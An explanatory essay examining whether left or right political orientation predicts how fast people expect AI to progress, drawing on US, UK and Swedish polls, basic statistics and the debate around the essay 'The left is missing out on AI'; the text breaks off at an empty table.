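# Does being on the left or the right predict how fast a person expects AI to progress?

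## What the question asks

How a person votes does not obviously predict whether they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to advance quickly or slowly. Voting helps predict an American's views on gun laws or abortion because the two main parties have disagreed about both for decades. Neither party has a settled position on when machines will match people across most mental work, the point that many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who agree on most of politics can also disagree about AI. Bernie Sanders, perhaps the best-known figure on the American left, now warns about its dangers. *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, describes him as differing from others on the left on this subject.

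Sanders's warning about danger shows that he takes AI seriously, but not when he expects that danger to arrive. The date matters to anyone who relies on expert forecasts of AI and wonders whether a forecaster's politics influenced them. To check whether expected dates differ by politics, we first have to separate them from people's other opinions about AI.

### Five things that polls run together

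A person's "view of AI" has at least five parts, though pollsters and commentators often treat it as a single thing. One part is a judgement of what AI can do now. The *expected pace* is how fast the person thinks AI will progress, and the *expected effect* is whether they think it will do good or harm, whatever its speed. The *preferred pace* is how fast they want it to progress. People also have policy preferences, such as whether governments should license the most powerful systems.

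One American poll, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers all five. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it in autumn 2025. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, which may have influenced its questions. Many of them concern "Expert-level AI", which the survey defined as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

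| What the answer measures | What the pollsters asked | What people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability | Whether AI can already do each thing on a list, will in some number of years, or never will | Just under half judged correctly whether AI can deceive humans |
| Expected pace | When each kind of AI will arrive, from "already exists" to "never" | Very few said never; people put Superhuman AI much later than Expert-level AI |
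| Expected effect | How likely advanced AI is to do humanity significant harm without proper safeguards | Half thought it very likely |
| Preferred pace | Whether they support an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds did |
| Policy preference | Which approaches to regulation they support | Rules like those for pharmaceuticals were among the top three choices of Democrats, Republicans and independents |

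Respondents' expectations differed from their wishes. Three-quarters of the sample thought that Expert-level AI will come, but 56% wanted nobody to develop it at all, or wanted development only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Most polls on the subject collect answers such as "AI is moving too fast", which express a wish about AI's speed rather than a forecast.

Careful surveys also combine separate questions. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported "slow, heavily regulated development", an option that ties a preferred pace to a policy. Someone who wanted rapid progress under strict rules could not express that view in answering the item. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), presents what looks like the same result as a demand for strong regulation and omits the word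 "slow".

### Who counts as an optimist

Most of the confusion comes from the word "optimist", which can describe someone who expects AI to progress quickly or someone who expects its effects to be good. A software founder may expect machines to do most office work within five years and look forward to it, while a union organiser expects the same and dreads it. A schoolteacher may think such machines would do a great deal of harm but not worry, believing they are fifty years off. A patient with an incurable illness may also believe they are fifty years off, and be bitterly disappointed because they could find the cure.

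"Optimist" can mean someone who expects AI soon, like the founder and the union organiser, or someone who expects it to do good, like the founder and the patient. It could even describe the schoolteacher, who thinks life will turn out all right because not much will happen. A stereotype would put the founder on the right and the organiser on the left. They disagree about nearly everything to do with AI, but they name the same year for its arrival. A wide political divide between them would therefore appear in a poll about AI's benefits but not in one about when it will arrive.

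Researchers do use "optimistic" to describe speed. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the public's forecasts as "more optimistic" than those of AI experts, meaning only that they are sooner. The same respondents were more often pessimistic about the result: 34% expected the technology to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction, while a little over a quarter expected it to be good. The forecasts are now out of date, but readers can still mistake "optimistic" about timing for "optimistic" about the result.

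The union organiser's outlook is common among people who think about AI for a living. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half also rated the risk of humans losing control of AI, possibly leading to catastrophe, at or above the level they consider acceptable. Calling these people optimists or pessimists would leave out either the fast progress they expect or the risk they see in it.

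### How to ask for a forecast

Surveys measure expected pace in different ways. The simplest is to offer bands of years, as the Future of Life Institute did. Another is to name a year and ask for a probability. In the GovAI survey, the median answer was a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Some surveys of experts instead name a probability and ask for the year. *Superintelligence reading group 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several of these and lists the years by which the median respondent saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of human-level AI.

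The definition of the target also affects the answer. GovAI's "high-level machine intelligence" has to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, whereas Expert-level AI has to equal skilled experts. A person could give quite different dates for the two without contradicting themselves, so polls that use different definitions can show a gap even if their respondents hold the same views.

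In a newer method, respondents read descriptions of several possible futures and say which one they expect reality to resemble. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the public. The wording is easy to misreport. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report in November 2025 after criticism. It had presented 23% as the experts' probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but the experts had estimated the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched that scenario. The two figures can differ a lot. A forecaster who is certain that about a quarter of the panel will say progress was rapid, whatever happens,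 could answer 23% and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

### Measuring left and right

Political orientation, a person's place on the left-right scale, is no easier to measure. One method is self-placement, in which people choose a point on a line from left to right, or from liberal to conservative in the United States. This is quick, but it assumes that everyone interprets the line the same way.

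American polls more often use party identification, the party that a person belongs to or leans towards. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2026), respondents who named neither main party got a follow-up question about which of the two they typically leaned towards. What the analyst then does with these leaners can matter more than it seems. In the institute's 2025 survey, 73% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought that Expert-level AI will come, against 84% of independents. The only political difference of any size lay between independents and everyone else, and an analyst who sorted the leaners into the two parties could have made it vanish. (That question was about whether such AI will come at all, which is weaker evidence on pace than a date.)

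The most laborious method is to build a scale from answers to policy questions. British researchers use two scales. *Measuring values in the British electorate* describes the left-right scale as concerned with equality and the libertarian-authoritarian scale as concerned with personal freedom. Researchers keep the two separate because, according to *The Measurement of Core Beliefs and Values* (2009), British people's attitudes to nationalisation, redistribution and government intervention are correlated with each other but largely unrelated to their attitudes on moral questions.

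The left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales can relate to attitudes to AI in opposite ways. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a score between -3 and +3. For robotic care assistants, the most right-wing third of respondents scored 0.1 points above the most left-wing third, but the most authoritarian third scored 0.3 points below the most libertarian. On driverless cars, left and right did not differ, while libertarians were half a point more favourable than authoritarians, a gap that a single left-right question would have missed. These scores measure the effect people expect AI to have and don't directly measure how soon they expect it.

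The link between economic and social views also changes from country to country. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated*, examined surveys from 99 nations and found that right-wing cultural views went together with left-wing economic views more often than with right-wing ones. Their explanation is that many people want protection from both the upheaval of traditions and poverty. The pattern is especially strong in post-communist countries, where people who value stability may favour the economic equality that the old order promised. Americans are unusual in that the two kinds of conservatism tend to go together, though mainly among people who follow politics closely and learn from party leaders which opinions belong together. A left-wing voter in Bucharest and one in Boston may therefore agree on taxes but little else. We can't assume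 that an American finding about the left and AI holds in other countries until someone repeats it there.

### What it means to predict

Even with good measures of politics and expected pace, "politics predicts pace" could mean three different things.

The simplest measure is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same question. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, a one-point gap on a question about AI's expected effect.

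A correlation, written *r*, uses the whole range of answers. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two measures have no straight-line relation, and its square is the share of variation they have in common. If political orientation and expected pace correlate at r = 0.1, then r² is 0.01, and politics accounts for 1% of the variation in people's forecasts. A correlation of this size can appear in a poll as a ten-point gap. If two parties are equal in size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other expect AGI within ten years, the correlation between party and answer is exactly 0.1. Someone who knew only a person's party could then guess that person's answer correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

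Two real examples show how widely correlations can vary. GovAI found a correlation of 0.69 between the effect people expected from high-level machine intelligence and their support for developing it, so the two shared about 48% of their variation. *Superintelligence reading group 2* reports a correlation of -0.017 between the age of people who had made public predictions about AI and the number of years they thought it would take, so those two shared almost none (about 0.03%).

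In the most demanding sense, "predicts" means that a difference remains after controlling for other traits, which the analyst does by holding them constant in a statistical model. If older people both lean right and expect slower progress, conservatives will expect slower progress on average even if politics has no effect. Comparing people of the same age avoids this problem. Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, and right-wing views were still associated with a more favourable score for seven of their eight uses of AI. A difference that remains after controls can still be tiny. For mental health chatbots, the left-right difference was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance in the sampling would easily produce, but the whole model, including both political scales and all the controls, explained about 1% of the variation in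 scores. The most it explained for any use was 16%, for facial recognition in policing.

In GovAI's regression, being a Republican predicted greater support for developing high-level machine intelligence than being an independent or choosing "other". The difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant.

None of these measures shows what causes a link between politics and forecasts. A party's supporters might adopt its leaders' view of AI, or people who expect machines to take their jobs soon might move towards a party that promises income support. Statistical controls do not settle which explanation is right, and they can hide a real effect of politics. For example, if partisans read different news and the news shifts their forecasts, holding news habits constant removes that effect from the estimate.

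There are four main views on how politics relates to the pace of AI progress people expect. The first is that left and right expect much the same pace and disagree mostly about how to respond. The second is that the left expects less of AI than the right does, because many on the left see the industry's promises as hype. The third is that AI is becoming a party issue, with the views of the two American parties' supporters moving further apart. The fourth is that other differences between people, such as age, sex or experience with AI, predict their forecasts better than politics does.

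## The view that left and right expect much the same pace

People may take their opinions on AI regulation or jobs from a party, but parties tell them little about whether machines will match skilled professionals in 2030 or in 2060, so left and right could easily give much the same forecasts. Polls support this view, but mostly indirectly, because few pollsters have asked for a date and compared the answers by party.

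### Whether advanced AI will come at all

The clearest party comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The pollsters defined expert-level and superhuman AI and gave examples of each. Expert-level AI would, among other things, run scientific research projects without human guidance, treat patients as well as specialist doctors do and carry out business plans lasting several years. Superhuman AI would invent new technologies, design better AI systems and solve mathematical problems that have gone unsolved for centuries. The pollsters then asked how respondents expected the development of each to go, and sorted them into those who thought it would come, those who thought something would prevent it and those who were unsure.

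| Group | Expert-level AI will come | Something will prevent it | Superhuman AI will come | Something will prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 15% | 67% | 23% |
| Democrats | 73% | 17% | 65% | 27% |
| Independents | 84% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Republicans | 72% | 18% | 67% | 22% |
| Men | 76% | 16% | 68% | 24% |
| Women | 74% | 14% | 66% | 21% |
| Aged 18–54 | 72% | 20% | 64% | 28% |
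| Aged 55 and over | 79% | 9% | 70% | 14% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 67% | 21% | 65% | 25% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 76% | 16% | 64% | 26% |
| Over $100,000 | 82% | 11% | 74% | 18% |
| No college degree | 72% | 17% | 65% | 24% |
| College degree | 80% | 12% | 70% | 20% |
| Says they have no knowledge of AI | 65% | 13% | 57% | 20% |
| Basic understanding | 76% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Working knowledge | 78% | 15% | 70% | 24% |
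| Advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 25% | 59% | 36% |
| Low score on a test of what AI can do | 59% | 26% | 54% | 31% |
| Moderate score | 74% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| High score | 86% | 8% | 77% | 15% |

Democrats and Republicans are one point apart on Expert-level AI and two points apart on Superhuman AI, with the order reversed. On Expert-level AI, the richest and poorest groups are 15 points apart, and people with high and low scores on the knowledge test are 27 points apart. (Rating oneself an expert has a different effect from scoring well. A quarter of the self-described experts thought something would prevent Expert-level AI, against 8% of the high scorers.)

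The 17% of adults who were content for companies to develop Expert-level AI in the ordinary way, or as quickly as possible, leaned Republican. So the same survey found a partisan difference in what people want but almost none in what they expect, as this view predicts.

The question has two other weaknesses as a measure of expected pace, besides leaving out the date. First, "prevent" covers both technical obstacles and government action. A Democrat who thinks the technology is ten years away but trusts Congress to ban it would count as a doubter, which may be why slightly more Democrats than Republicans expect something to stop Superhuman AI. Second, the pollsters told respondents that several large companies were working on Expert-level AI and that many researchers think the step from there to Superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Reading the same briefing may have brought the parties'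 answers closer together.

The survey did ask for dates as well, but the text of the published results gives no party breakdown of them.

### How large a gap the survey could miss

A one-point gap in a sample does not mean that the gap in the whole population is one point. The published results don't state how many Democrats and Republicans took part, but 700 of each is a reasonable assumption, leaving 600 independents. The standard error of the difference between two percentages, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

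√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. With shares of 0.73 and 0.72 and 700 people in each party, it comes to about 0.024, or 2.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, a little under 5 points either way. The true gap on Expert-level AI could therefore be anything from Democrats about six points ahead to Republicans about four points ahead.

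Even that range is probably too narrow. The survey's stated margin of 2.2 points for the full sample is what a simple random sample of 2,000 would give. It makes no allowance for weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In a comparable online poll, described below, this allowance widened the margin by about a third. The same adjustment to the range above would give about 6 points.

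The result rules out a large party gap on this question, but not a small one. To measure the gap to within two points, a pollster would need about 3,800 people from each party, before any allowance for weighting. Even a gap at the edge of the range would do little to help predict an individual's answer. If the parties were equal in size and six points apart, party and answer would correlate at about r = 0.07, and party would account for less than 0.5% of the variation in answers.

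Independents lead both parties by 11 or 12 points, a gap too big for sampling error alone to explain easily. Some of the gap may reflect knowledge, since the high scorers on the test were disproportionately independents. It may also be a quirk of this sample, because independents came last in the next poll.

### What AI will do in ten years

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to measuring expected pace, because it fixes the date. In August 2025 the polling firm asked 1,122 American adults how capable AI would be "a decade from now" at 22 tasks, compared with people who do them professionally. On average across the tasks, 27% of Democrats, 23% of independents and 31% of Republicans said AI would be better than the professionals. Adding those who said "about equal" brings Democrats to 49% and Republicans to 52%. (These averages, and those in the table below, come from YouGov's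 rounded figures for each task.)

The gap varies by task. Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans expected AI to be better at predicting the stock market (42%) and writing legislation (22%). Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be better at forecasting the weather and making complex ethical decisions. Republicans were much more likely to expect it to be better at writing novels (28% to 16%), creating visual art (36% to 25%) and composing music (29% to 19%).

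With 398 Democrats and 297 Republicans in the sample, the gap on any one task has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points after weighting. Only the gaps on those three creative tasks and on choosing job candidates exceed it, and about one of the 22 comparisons would do so by chance. Whether a machine's novel will be better than a novelist's is also partly a matter of taste. Someone may expect AI to write fluent novels very soon and still think them worse than human ones because no person wrote them.

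The difference is larger when people are sorted by how they voted in 2024, and this result fits least well with the view that left and right expect the same pace. On average, 24% of Kamala Harris's voters and 31% of Donald Trump's expected AI to be better than professionals. The gap grows to about eight points when "about equal" answers are included. Voters may follow politics more closely than other party supporters, and so have more partisan opinions.

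The poll also asked how capable AI is *now* at ten of the tasks, so we can separate what people think AI can already do from how much they expect it to improve. The table shows the average share in each group who rated AI better than professionals at those ten tasks.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 21.1% | 17.4% | 24.5% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
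| In a decade | 30.2% | 26.2% | 35.2% | 26.8% | 34.2% |
| Rise, in points | 9.1 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

Trump voters rate AI in ten years' time higher than Harris voters do, but they also rate today's AI higher, by about the same amount. If expected pace means how much a person thinks AI will improve over a period, the two groups barely differ, and their disagreement is about how good AI is now. This is the best evidence for the view, but it is rough, because the share of people who put AI above professionals can rise by ten points in both groups even if one group expects much bigger improvements.

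An earlier poll by the same firm found a difference in the opposite direction. For *Views on AI* (2023), YouGov asked respondents whether people in 100 years' time would see the internet, the smartphone or AI as the most revolutionary technology. AI was chosen by 47% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans, a gap that sampling error could explain. The question measures eventual importance rather than speed, but if one party's supporters consistently expected more of AI, the difference ought to run in the same direction in both polls.

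### What local officials expect

If opinions on AI divide by party, they should divide more sharply among politicians than among the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023, after it. The officials gave their views on 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, such as those on jobs, surveillance and the American economy, and on 15 policies and regulation in general.

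After controls for age, sex, education, race, local politics and other factors, party predicted people's expectations for only two of the 17 effects. Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats about physical health and quality of life, by about a third of a point on a scale from -2 to 2. Party also predicted support for regulation in general and for 13 of the 15 policies, and these gaps were usually much larger. The gap on universal basic income was about 1.7 points on the same scale. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed that government should regulate AI.

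These officials were therefore far more divided over policy than over the effects they expected. The count of two may be a little low, though. Each official answered only some of the questions. Hatz and colleagues filled in the missing answers statistically and used a strict test to avoid false positives, which makes real differences easier to miss. When they treated "don't know" as a missing answer instead of a neutral one, 21 more results became significant across all the traits in the model.

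These results are only indirect evidence about pace, since none of the survey's main questions asked when any kind of AI would arrive. An official who thinks AI will stall should expect it to have little effect on jobs or innovation by 2050, so if one party widely expected a stall, its answers should have clustered near "no effect". But a party's average may not reveal such a cluster, because a party whose members all expect no change has the same average as one split evenly between people who expect great gains and people who expect great losses.

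### Surveys that asked for dates

GovAI's 2018 survey, by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, asked for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 73% that it would be developed by 2068, compared with 88% among everyone else. Combining all the answers, Zhang and Dafoe estimated that the public saw an even chance of it by 2026.

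Zhang and Dafoe's main analysis of party measures whether people support developing AI, not how fast they expect it to progress. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of developing AI in general, by a fifth of a standard deviation (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average answer). The difference was about half as large for high-level machine intelligence. Zhang and Dafoe warned readers not to make much of the political results, because the differences were small and the uncertainty wide. Their appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, charts the forecasts by demographic subgroup, but its text doesn't compare the parties. The survey also predates ChatGPT by four years, so even a clear party split in its forecasts would now be mainly of historical interest.

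Later polls also asked when people expect advanced AI. According to Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. Public First also reports that 55% expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. These figures are for Americans as a whole. The 2025 poll compared the parties on a related question and found people on both sides torn over whether slowing AI down is possible. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked American adults to guess how many years remain until AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. A proper test would sort answers like these by politics.

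The most detailed study of when the public expects AI developments to happen comes from Sweden. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024, asking whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Only 28% thought that computers or robots would ever do all jobs as well as humans, and about 13% expected this within ten years.

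The study analyses the dates people gave by age, sex, education and knowledge of AI, but not by politics. Swedes with more education had about two and a half times the odds of belonging to a group that was broadly optimistic about AI's effects, rather than one that expected little benefit or harm. But education had no significant correlation with their dates for any of the six developments. Politics could likewise shape what people hope and fear from AI without shaping the dates they expect for these developments.

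People who expected good outcomes sooner also tended to expect bad ones sooner. Among Swedes who expected both a major improvement in living standards and a major rise in unemployment, the correlation between their dates for the two was 0.59. The correlation between the dates for better living standards and for superintelligent machines beyond human control was 0.53. If people expected outcomes they liked to come soon and outcomes they disliked to come late, these correlations should be weak or negative. They seem instead to reflect a general belief about how fast AI moves, which someone could hold whatever their politics. The study doesn't show whether left-wing and right-wing Swedes share that belief.

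### The missing question

The main objection to this view is that pollsters have rarely asked the question that would test it. Suppose that every Democrat who thinks Expert-level AI will come expects it in 2060, and every Republican who thinks so expects it in 2030. The Future of Life Institute's table would look exactly as it does now, even though the parties would be 30 years apart. Polls on whether AI is advancing too quickly can't help, since they measure preferred pace. (The parties are close there too, at 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in a poll by YouGov (2026).)

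The decade-ahead poll answers part of the objection. If Democrats expected expert-level systems 30 years later than Republicans do, far fewer of them should expect AI to match or beat professionals by 2035. But the parties' averages are about two points apart, and those of Harris and Trump voters about eight. These figures are compatible with a small lag between left and right but hard to reconcile with a lag of decades.

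The parties may also look alike because many people are guessing. A Democrat and a Republican who have never thought about AI's future will give equally arbitrary answers, and two large groups of arbitrary answers have similar averages. There is some evidence of this in YouGov's polling. YouGov first asked the decade-ahead question in June 2023, and the replies changed little over the next two years, despite rapid progress in AI. The share expecting AI to be better than professionals rose from 55% to 57% for translation and from 42% to 44% for creating software, and fell from 30% to 23% for driving. People following the technology closely would probably have revised their forecasts more. Agreement based on guesses could disappear quickly if party leaders started telling their supporters what to expect.

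The evidence supports only a limited claim, that among the American public up to 2025, party had at most a modest relation to how capable people expected AI to become. Polls of this size would probably have revealed a gap of 15 points or more. It is still unknown whether Democrats and Republicans would give the same dates for AI progress. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked 2,000 people for both their party and when they expected AI to advance, so cross-tabulating those answers would provide the first direct test.

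## The view that the left expects less of AI than the right

Polls that find little difference between Democratic and Republican voters don't measure the views of the people who write articles, books and speeches about AI. In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in his Transformer essay *The left is missing out on AI* that among these people, the left is the side that doubts AI. Replies from several left-wing writers help distinguish doubting AI from expecting it to progress slowly.

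### How the argument runs

Kagan-Kans says that the left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI at once. He traces this to the idea that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only predicts the next word. The description is fair in a narrow sense. In training, the model learns from an enormous amount of human writing to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next. To answer a question, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, concluded in a speech published in December 2025 that AI is "just a word guessing program". Kagan-Kans found versions of this claim in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1.

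Kagan-Kans gives most of the credit for the idea to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who with three colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. Bender argues that a model has access only to the form of language, not to the things that words describe, so training on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Because this is a claim about what is possible in principle, no improvement in the models could refute it. Kagan-Kans thinks that many people who repeat it have mistaken a philosophical position for a measurement of what AI can do.

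Critics who say AI can do little have to explain why investors have put trillions of dollars into it. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence a con that makes money for the people selling it. Doctorow likewise says that technology executives need to keep the market believing in growth until the next bubble arrives.

Kagan-Kans thinks the left has this habit because left-wing readers listen to universities and not to companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, says that the scientists most confident of rapid progress have tended to move into industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. Those who stay in universities are therefore more sceptical on average, and peer review is so slow that their papers often describe systems a generation or two old. Kagan-Kans thinks the split has probably made industry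 too optimistic as well. He sees near-universal agreement on the right that the technology is real, both among people who want to speed it up and in the anti-tech wing around Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

This shows that the left expects slower progress only if prominent left-wing writers doubt what AI can do now, their doubt leads them to expect slow progress, and they represent the left as a whole.

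### What left-wing writers doubt

The quotations show that some left-wing writers think little of AI, but Kagan-Kans chose the quotations. One sentence from each of four magazines is too small a sample to represent their coverage of AI. He also chose the quotations from conservative magazines, including one from a writer in Commentary who says the models "are getting better all the time". For a fair comparison, readers would classify every article on AI that both groups of magazines published over the same period, without knowing where each article came from.

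People on the left provide better evidence. Catherine Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. In *The Critics are Right*, a response to Kagan-Kans, she says that anyone on the left of AI policy has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread there. A writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin had complained earlier, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, that the left by and large "isn't seriously engaging with AI". Both writers are themselves exceptions, since they are on the left and take AI seriously. Both also wanted to change the left, which gave them some reason to overstate the problem.

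Other observers don't see a consensus. *The left need sharper AI politics*, a column in The New York Times, compares left-wing discourse on AI to "a collection of irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". According to a historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay, humanities scholars mostly worry about students using AI before they have learned to do the work themselves, a worry that only makes sense if AI can do the work.

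Gita Jackson, a self-described "hard leftist", defends the word-prediction view in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson argues that a calculation done billions of times is still only a calculation, so the models are still pattern-matching machines that can't reason. Kagan-Kans had argued that predicting words across millions of different cases forces a model to build a picture of the world, and that companies now also train models to work through problems step by step. Jackson replies that Kagan-Kans offers no evidence for the first claim.

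We would learn less about AI's abilities from settling that dispute than either side implies. A chess program only does arithmetic and, in Bender's sense, doesn't understand chess, but it beats every human player. Someone could agree with Bender about meaning and still expect machines to do most office work by 2030.

### From doubt to forecast

A few left-wing writers do forecast how fast AI will progress. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". This soon looked wrong. Kagan-Kans points out that Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within weeks, and he credits them with making AI capable of changing daily life.

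Doctorow expects companies to replace good workers with bad AI, which will then vanish and leave nobody to do the work. Bender and Hanna say that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Both predictions are about AI's effects, but they imply low expectations for the technology itself.

Other people on the left are just as rude about AI but still expect it to change a great deal. Lewis (2026), in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, a Guardian column, jokes that the head of the AI company Anthropic has at least "built a predictive text model". Yet the column's introduction describes history rushing "headlong into an automated future". Yanis Varoufakis (2026), who was finance minister in Greece's left-wing government in 2015, argues in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that AI is a bubble about to burst and that it is also about to prove its doubters wrong. The bubble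 he describes is the business of selling subscriptions, which the Chinese company DeepSeek undercut in January 2025 with a free service. A crash could ruin the companies that sell AI without making the models any worse.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, is the clearest example of someone who doubts AI without predicting that it will progress slowly. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Factory owners had adopted the "wide frame", which made pieces of cloth that workers stitched into stockings. The seams soon gave way, but the stockings took less time and skill to make, so the machine threatened the livelihoods of people who made better ones. Merchant thinks AI could do the same. He accepts that it is useful for writing code,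 and says that in ten years it might be central to the average office or only peripheral. He is less concerned with how powerful AI is than with what managers can do with it.

Kelly Hayes introduces another interview with him, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". Someone with this view would answer yes if a survey asked whether AI will transform society, even if they expected the models to improve slowly.

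### Distrust as a method

Several people on the left defend their doubt as a sensible response to claims from companies with something to sell. Jackson asks who benefits from any such claim. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, attributes the hostility in left-leaning circles partly to "well-earned distrust". Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the word-prediction view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had spent the previous decade or so fixated on cryptocurrencies, which seem to him useless for producing anything.

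People closer to the industry give further reasons. Merchant notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said many companies blame AI for layoffs that had other causes. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, also published in Transformer, Hashim says the Anthropic chief executive's policy proposals are so timid compared with his warnings that people can easily dismiss the warnings as hype.

A small calculation shows why this distrust is reasonable and where it stops. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is close. An executive then announces that it is. The reader believes that executives would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, because the announcement attracts investors either way. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader's new probability is

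(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

The announcement has moved the reader by one percentage point, so ignoring it would do no harm. But the reader still thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is true, and lowering that estimate takes some other reason, such as poor results in independent tests. Kagan-Kans's best point is that some writers reject what the companies say and then, without such a reason, treat the technology itself as worthless.

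This kind of distrust also depends on who owns AI, which can change. In April 2025 the policy analyst Anton Leicht told Pethokoukis (2025), in *The political economy of AI*, that the technology industry's alignment with the right often came from backlash and frustration, and that he wasn't certain it would last. An older left-wing tradition also expects a great deal from machines. Alex Williams, a political scientist, says in AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that left-wing full automation would require placing AI under the people's control, presumably through the state. If a government that the left trusted ran the leading laboratories, people on the left who judge claims about AI by who benefits might reach a different view of whom to believe.

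Bracy makes no forecast in her reply. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society enough to require a political programme. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it also means they can oppose the industry energetically without forming a view about how fast AI will progress.

### Whether the writers speak for the left

Kagan-Kans qualifies his claim, since he finds left-of-centre politicians more alert than intellectuals. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, told him that constituents are the reason. They come to Bores worried about what AI can do, and he doesn't hear them dismissing it.

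In a longer reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant (2026) points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to local campaigns against data centres and to the popular strikes by actors and screenwriters in 2023. He credits much of this to left-liberal criticism. His examples rebut the charge that the left has abandoned the subject, but they aren't evidence of how fast the left expects AI to improve, since people can oppose a data centre whatever they think its computers will be able to do.

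People outside the left also doubt AI progress. Dean Ball, who used to write AI policy in Trump's White House, says that people on Bluesky, in academia and in centre-left policy circles still often claim that AI is "hitting a wall". But he also thinks this is the most common belief among governments and civil society in middle-ranking powers, whatever their politics. Zvi, who quotes Ball in the newsletter *AI #162*, adds that many people in the White House badly want AI to be hitting a wall.

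### Sorting public figures

Left-wing skeptics of AI progress are easy to find. We compiled the table below to see whether the other three combinations of politics and forecast exist. It includes only people who have held political office or who describe themselves as left or right, and only dated statements about AI's abilities or its pace of progress.

Two of the statements come from Trump's advisers. Bannon told Axios in May 2025 that entry-level office and technology jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated". In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong.

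| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
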